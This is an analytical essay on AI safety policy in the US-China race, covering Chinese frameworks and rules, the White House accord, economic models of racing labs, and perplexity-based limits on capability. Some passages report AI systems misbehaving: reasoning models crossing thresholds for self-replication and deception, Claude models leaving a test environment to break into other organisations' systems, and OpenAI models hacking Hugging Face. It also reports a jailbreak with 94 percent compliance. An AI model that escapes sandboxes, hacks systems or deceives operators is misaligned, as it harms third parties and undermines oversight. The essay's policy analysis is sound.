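Shanghai AI Laboratory, the least commercial of China's developers, has produced the country's most detailed work on loss of control. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a frontier safety framework with two kinds of threshold. If a model crosses a "yellow line", the developer should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

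The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework in seven areas, including self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Those results are old, but the tests cover much the same dangers as the American frameworks. However, the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, because it comes from a research institute.

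DeepSeek has published less. Its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in Nature in September 2025, rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, roughly equal to an early version of GPT-4o. The rating improved with DeepSeek's separate filtering system switched on, but people who download the weights don't get that filter.

That same month CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. But the gap is probably too large to be explained by who did the testing, and DeepSeek's own account of a model that relies on an outside filter also supports the finding.

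In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a free model that classifies prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. It helps against misuse but does little about loss of control. Zhipu signed the international commitments on frontier AI made in Seoul in May 2024, which asked companies to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it didn't publish one in time. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that promised in December 2024 to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams, but neither has disclosed how many people work on its team.

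| Developer | Military tie | Reply | Main published safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Alleged support for military and intelligence operations | None to Reuters | Safety tests in its R1 paper |
| Alibaba | Alleged help with operations against American targets | Denies it | A free filter for harmful content |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alleged help with military modernisation | Denies it | International commitments, no framework by the deadline |
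| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear | – | A framework with red lines, and tests for loss of control |

### What Chinese rules require before release

Chinese developers face a stricter check before release than American ones, but it mostly covers content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities. In practice, officials also test the model by asking it questions, and the company can't launch until they are satisfied.

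A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, tells companies how to test. It lists 31 risks, of which the first eight concern violations of "core socialist values" and the rest include discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions. It must also measure the model's refusal rate in two ways:

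| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Required refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% |

The second test is meant to stop a cautious company from having its model refuse every question about Chinese politics or history. This requirement is better drafted than the "minimal refusal rates" clause that the Pentagon proposed to OpenAI, because a developer can't meet one target by ignoring the other. But a model that would deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer could still pass, because none of the 31 risks the questions cover concerns either behavior.

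The 2024 text listed long-term dangers for developers to pay attention to, such as deception, self-replication and self-modification, but set no test for them. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control at more length, but it is guidance and sets no threshold at which a company must stop. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very dangerous system and run it internally without registering it.

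These rules make safety staffing at Chinese companies hard to interpret. A company may employ many people to keep its chatbot within political limits and call them a safety team. Very little of their work aims to prevent serious harm, though the same staff and filters could be used for that purpose.

### What can be learned when both sides are hidden

Comparing these four developers can refute simple theories, but it can't measure the effect of military sponsorship. DeepSeek grew with funding from its founder's hedge fund, without outside investors pressing for returns, and still published little about safety. A developer can therefore do little safety work even without investor pressure. The Chinese state backs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published tests for loss of control, so state backing doesn't rule out such work.

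Going further would require knowing which developers have military ties and which do serious safety work, and outsiders often have to guess at both. Suppose half of all developers have substantial military ties, and 30 percent of those do serious safety work, compared with 60 percent of the others. If researchers misjudge the ties of three developers in ten at random, they will find serious safety work at 39 percent of the developers they classify as having ties and 51 percent of the rest. If they also misjudge the safety work of two developers in ten at random, those figures will be about 43 and 51 percent. The measured gap will then be about 7 percentage points instead of 30, and researchers would need some 1,500 developers for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

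Mistakes about which Chinese companies have military ties won't be random, because American officials look for such ties in the companies they worry about, and those companies have a motive to deny them. Chinese developers also have fewer chips than American ones, and they often release their models' weights, which means they can't fix a model later. Either difference could affect safety investment without military involvement.

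### The argument for moving faster

Americans who want to develop AI quickly generally argue that the country that builds the most powerful AI first will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage. They believe China is close enough to win and would use the advantage badly. They conclude that the United States shouldn't adopt safety rules, because the rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones.

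*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) shows how far this thinking has spread in American politics. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium and heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China" (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

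Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted a comfortable American lead partly because it would leave time for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, but a lead helps safety only if the leader eventually uses some of it for that work.

### How big the lead is

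President Donald Trump thinks America's lead over China is large and draws the opposite conclusion. In late September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

If the president is right that America is far ahead, the United States has time for more safety work. The 18-day delay in Gan's example would use up a tenth of a six-month national lead, and the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release would use up about 15 percent. If the lead is only a few weeks, a delay would be much riskier, but he also couldn't dismiss cooperation on the grounds that America is far ahead.

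An American lab usually has an American rival much closer behind it than any Chinese one, so the national lead over China doesn't protect a lab that slows down alone. A rule that delayed all American developers equally would leave their order unchanged and reduce only the lead over China. The argument from rivalry is therefore weakest against short, shared delays and stronger against a pause of a year or two.

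Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The summer's best-known AI attack doesn't fit that picture well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them for defence. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the team turned to an open Chinese model instead.

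### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has warned about this kind of talk for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave identified three dangers. Talk of a race can discourage careful thought and make the other side suspicious, even if nobody is racing. An actual race does further harm by rewarding haste. If somebody won, power would become highly concentrated. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was much less evidence of a Chinese dash to AGI than American rhetoric implied, and that the rhetoric could cause the race it described.

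Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The best evidence for this view is the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. It sets targets for how widely the economy uses AI, including 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, but none for reaching AGI.

China may have no state crash programme to build AGI, but several well-funded Chinese companies are trying to build it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in February 2025 that it was his company's first aim. American developers would face Chinese competition with or without a state programme, but a government can more easily negotiate limits with a state that hasn't staked its security on building AGI first.

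China's limited access to chips makes its intentions harder to read, because a country short of chips would look much the same from outside as one that had chosen restraint. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can license is the H200, a second-tier chip, and that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions again in November. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

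### Whether haste makes the lead worth having

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to think that the United States could lose by racing. First, China might win. Second, the race might start a war, because neither side can count the other's AI systems as it counts missiles, and each might strike early if it feared that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. Third, the winner might lose control of the AI it had built, in which case it would hardly matter which country had won.

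Some argue that espionage could make any American advantage short-lived. If China can steal or copy American models, racing ahead also moves China forward. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer of using thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The risk of theft and copying is a good argument for better security, which is itself safety work and often slows a lab down.

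A Chinese AGI could also escape control, so the danger of losing control doesn't by itself settle whether the United States should hurry. In a made-up example, the United States has a 60 percent chance of reaching AGI first without haste, and a 5 percent risk of losing control if it does. Haste raises these figures to 75 and 15 percent. If China gets there first, its risk of losing control is 20 percent in either case. If a safe American victory is worth 1 and a loss of control 0, haste is the better choice for anyone who values a safe Chinese victory at less than about 0.56. If haste raises the American risk to 25 percent instead, it is the worse choice even for someone who thinks a safe Chinese victory is worth nothing.

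Two people who agree entirely about China can therefore disagree about speed, if one thinks haste adds 10 percentage points of risk and the other thinks it adds 20. Nobody has measured how much risk haste adds. It is odd that American politicians discuss this so little, given how much they talk about the size of the lead.

### Trump's refusal and the official talks

In mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins. On September 29 he said that he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. He had earlier summed up his objection by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each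 other."

His own officials were negotiating with China at the time. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but the Biden administration had held one in Geneva in May 2024.

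Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to disclose. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text called it AI.

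An incident channel is compatible with Trump's refusal because it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, and it might reduce the risk of a misunderstanding after an AI-driven cyberattack. The part of the talks most likely to affect safety investment is a plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Bessent described the plan in a November 10 speech covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better shared tests would make safety work cheaper in both countries, though tests for hacking ability would be hard to share.

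The next session of the dialogue was due in November. In October a Chinese spokeswoman declined to give a date or say who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Neither government seems to have announced since then that it took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and leave AI weapons to choose the targets. Biden and Xi had reached a more specific understanding in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

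The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It says that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement restricts how the two states use AI and wouldn't require DeepSeek or OpenAI to do any more testing.

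## The White House accord and proposals to limit speed

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an AI safety agreement with six American companies. The same day, he said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. The accord commits the companies to controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Two economic models from the same autumn suggest that this omission matters a lot, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to discuss limits of their own.

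### Four layers of control

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers they agreed to:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into computer systems. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats.
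- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about break-ins followed a series of incidents. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems.

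The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start".

Basu also cites a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the board committee may be the most useful of the four layers, because it lets safety staff and auditors bypass executives who won't listen.

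### Deadlines and auditors

Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of relations with the companies. It began work in mid-October and told them to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

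| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

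These deadlines are easy to check but don't require much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already have safety teams, so they could meet the first one without hiring anyone. A company can also hire an auditor in December and wait a long time for the audit, because there is no deadline for completing it.

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits calls the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm would gain from stricter rules about who may do audits, but the question is fair. The Future of Life Institute has already argued with developers over whether testers are independent when the developers pay them.

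Pentagon and intelligence officials also help oversee the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over its use restrictions, is a vice chair. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, so Michael has a reason to dislike audits that delay a launch, though there is no sign that he has tried to weaken them.

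### Gan's model of labs that share a danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan examines whether better audits would slow the companies down, adding competitors to the model behind the 18-day delay and applying it to the accord. Each of three labs starts with the same split of computing power as before, including 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety, and again takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts.

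Research speed again varies with the square root of computing power, which doubles every six months. Halving the research share therefore delays the lab by only 4.1 months, from 18 to 22.1, because new chips make up for much of the cut.

The danger at any moment is:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The terms mean the following:

- The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, provided that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a chance of about 11 percent.
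- h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. It depends on how capable the model is.
- k is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, per unit of added capability.
- v is the speed at which capability rises, so k × v disappears during a pause but h does not.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains after applying it. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36.

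Danger rises as models become more capable and falls as researchers learn more about safety. Delay means people live with each model's dangers for longer, but researchers also know more by the time the next model arrives.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who finish at the same time has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

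Gan calculates how far cumulative hazard would have to fall for each lab to accept waiting another month. If a common rule bound all three labs, a cut of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because it would just offset the delay in profits. A racing lab would require a cut of about 8.3 points. The delay in profits accounts for 0.25 of that, and another 0.5 arises because the lab counts only its own third of the hazard. The remaining 7.5 points offset its lower chance of winning the prize.

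The main results are:

| Situation | Share of computing for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| A common rule may delay them by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
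| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The risk under the common rule falls further, to 4.1 percent, if the labs also spend 25 percent on safety.

Limiting research to 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power nearly halts it at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so by the end each lab's 0.06 percent is more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start.

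### How much audits could achieve

The accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so in Gan's model the labs keep racing. Audits can help only by increasing safety work or making it more productive, but the labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up. When safety work gets 25 percent, the labs put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers.

That is an artefact of the model, in which labs earn nothing from serving customers. A real lab that stopped serving them would lose its revenue. If the labs instead kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk under Gan's equations would be about 46 percent, nearly the same as under the common rule with a 12-month limit. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

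Even with the faster race, a fall from 75 to 53.6 percent would be a very large improvement, though the common rule would bring a much larger one. The accord's bigger weakness is that it doesn't ask any company to raise its safety share, let alone multiply it by five.

One lab acting alone achieves little. If it adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

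Open publication slows the labs as much as the common rule does. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and more research by any lab would move the whole industry closer to danger. This effect requires complete and immediate publication, which foreign developers could also read.

### Where the numbers weaken or fail

All of these figures depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize so that the labs in the model would choose a 50 percent research share. The model shows how strong the prize would have to be if its other assumptions were right, but not whether a prize is what drives real labs.

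The prize matters less when the danger is lower. At a 75 percent risk, removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if this is the first change made, but 39 percent if each lab already counts all the hazard from its own research. The average of the two is 65 percent. At a 25 percent risk, the average falls to 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger cause. The common rule still lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent in that case.

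The calibration fails if the risk is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience for profits and the externality are then enough to push the labs past a 50 percent research share without any prize. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10 percent, below that threshold. Gan's figure should be higher than theirs because it is conditional on AI reaching the dangerous period and going through it at full speed, but it's uncomfortable that a model of the race fails so close to mainstream opinion.

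The calibration also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. When the same danger is concentrated in less time, labs have more reason to get through it quickly. If the prize keeps its original strength, labs that could finish in a year put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

Most of the benefit of delay depends on safety researchers learning as time passes. If they learned nothing, a slower race would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the original safety share needs no dedicated computing power. A long delay would help less if safety researchers learn mostly from the newest models, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

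### When companies can keep to a slower pace

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, which makes restraint possible without a government. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

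The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 40 percent a year and a rival's full-speed progress lowers it by 30 percent. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the risk above it is constant. The model then gives these results:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms do | Reason |
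|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race | Racing together adds 5 points to yearly profit growth, more than the risk takes away |
| 5–20% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects | Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that always races |
| Above 20% | Pace | Slowing down costs a firm 20 points of growth, less than the risk it avoids |

The first row is the worrying one for everyone outside the two firms, because both firms would accept a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. They count only their own lost profits. An agreement between them wouldn't help, since neither wants to slow down.

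The firms may also put off slowing down for too long. If they are already far above the threshold, they would lose so much by waiting for safety research to catch up that they keep racing, even when they could have held a slower pace from the beginning.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm develop a model in secret for a fixed time before releasing it, so a firm can sprint while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. The rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, but it can't erase the lead. With the same made-up numbers, a yearly risk of 6 percent and future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, the firms keep to the agreed pace only if they would discover each other's sprints within about eight months. At a risk of 8 percent, that limit rises to almost two years, because a race would do both firms more harm.

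Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far stronger than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators work inside each company and reveal its progress before it releases a model. The accord's auditors could do this, but only if they told the other companies what they found. A military contract that classified a lab's progress would instead hide it from those companies.

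### A limit based on predicting text

Companies that want to limit capability need a way to measure it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Labs would agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a particular milestone in their ability to monitor AI behaviour. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, with the milestone as the safety threshold.

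The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models score on internal code kept out of their training. The score is the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37 percent, and the later models about 47 percent.

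A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on chips because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, and a limit on chips would not account for those gains. An evaluator at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, made this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Pachocki also accepted a disadvantage by publishing the figures, since they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

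On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked all the leading labs to agree on limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Their essay names no outside body to check compliance.

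Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but also raised three problems, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Second, a lab can shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Third, a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

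The first problem shows up clearly in OpenAI's older models, which Kaplan compared using Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model.

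Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same ratio held at the leading labs, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown the limit could achieve, since labs would work harder on whatever it didn't restrict.

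That would still be a substantial delay. Pachocki also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's examples are better arguments against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The labs also can't yet compare their scores. Each tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI has no known equivalent at Anthropic. An outside body could fix this by keeping a secret test that no lab has trained on. In reply, Kaplan also raises the idea of evaluators working inside the labs.

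### Competition law, cheating and foreign rivals

Competitors who agree to hold back a better product may violate antitrust law. Even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites. The US Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of banning them outright. A shared safety test would probably be easier to justify under this rule than a shared speed limit. Companies that slow down by watching each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, face less legal risk because they need no agreement. Congress could also remove most of the antitrust risk by imposing the speed limit itself.

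Some critics think such a law would mainly protect today's leading companies, which is a danger if the rules are expensive for small developers to follow. A limit on capability would do less to shut out newcomers, because it restricts only the companies that have reached it and gives everyone else time to catch up.

Cheating is a more serious problem, especially under a strict rule. If two labs in Gan's model kept to the 0.06 percent research share and a third secretly used 1 percent, the third would finish about 23 months earlier and have roughly a 74 percent chance of winning the prize. To catch it, an inspector would have to notice less than 1 percent of a lab's computing power going to the wrong kind of research, when safety and capability research are hard to tell apart. Inspectors could enforce a looser rule more easily because a lab would have to divert far more computing power to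 gain the same lead.

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which is the strongest reason to doubt its 69-month result. The common rule would add 51 months to the dangerous period, so if Chinese developers didn't slow down, the United States would need a lead of more than four years to stay ahead, which nobody credible thinks it has.

A much shorter delay would still help. By Gan's figures, halving every American lab's research share would cause a 4.1-month delay and lower the risk from 75 to about 66 percent. That delay would use up most, but not all, of a six-month national lead.

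Anything longer probably requires China to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. Each would then need to see the other's progress, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on doesn't let them do that. Other writers have proposed that each country could deter the other from racing by threatening to sabotage its data centres. Such threats might enforce restraint without much trust, but a false alarm about a rival's progress could start a war.
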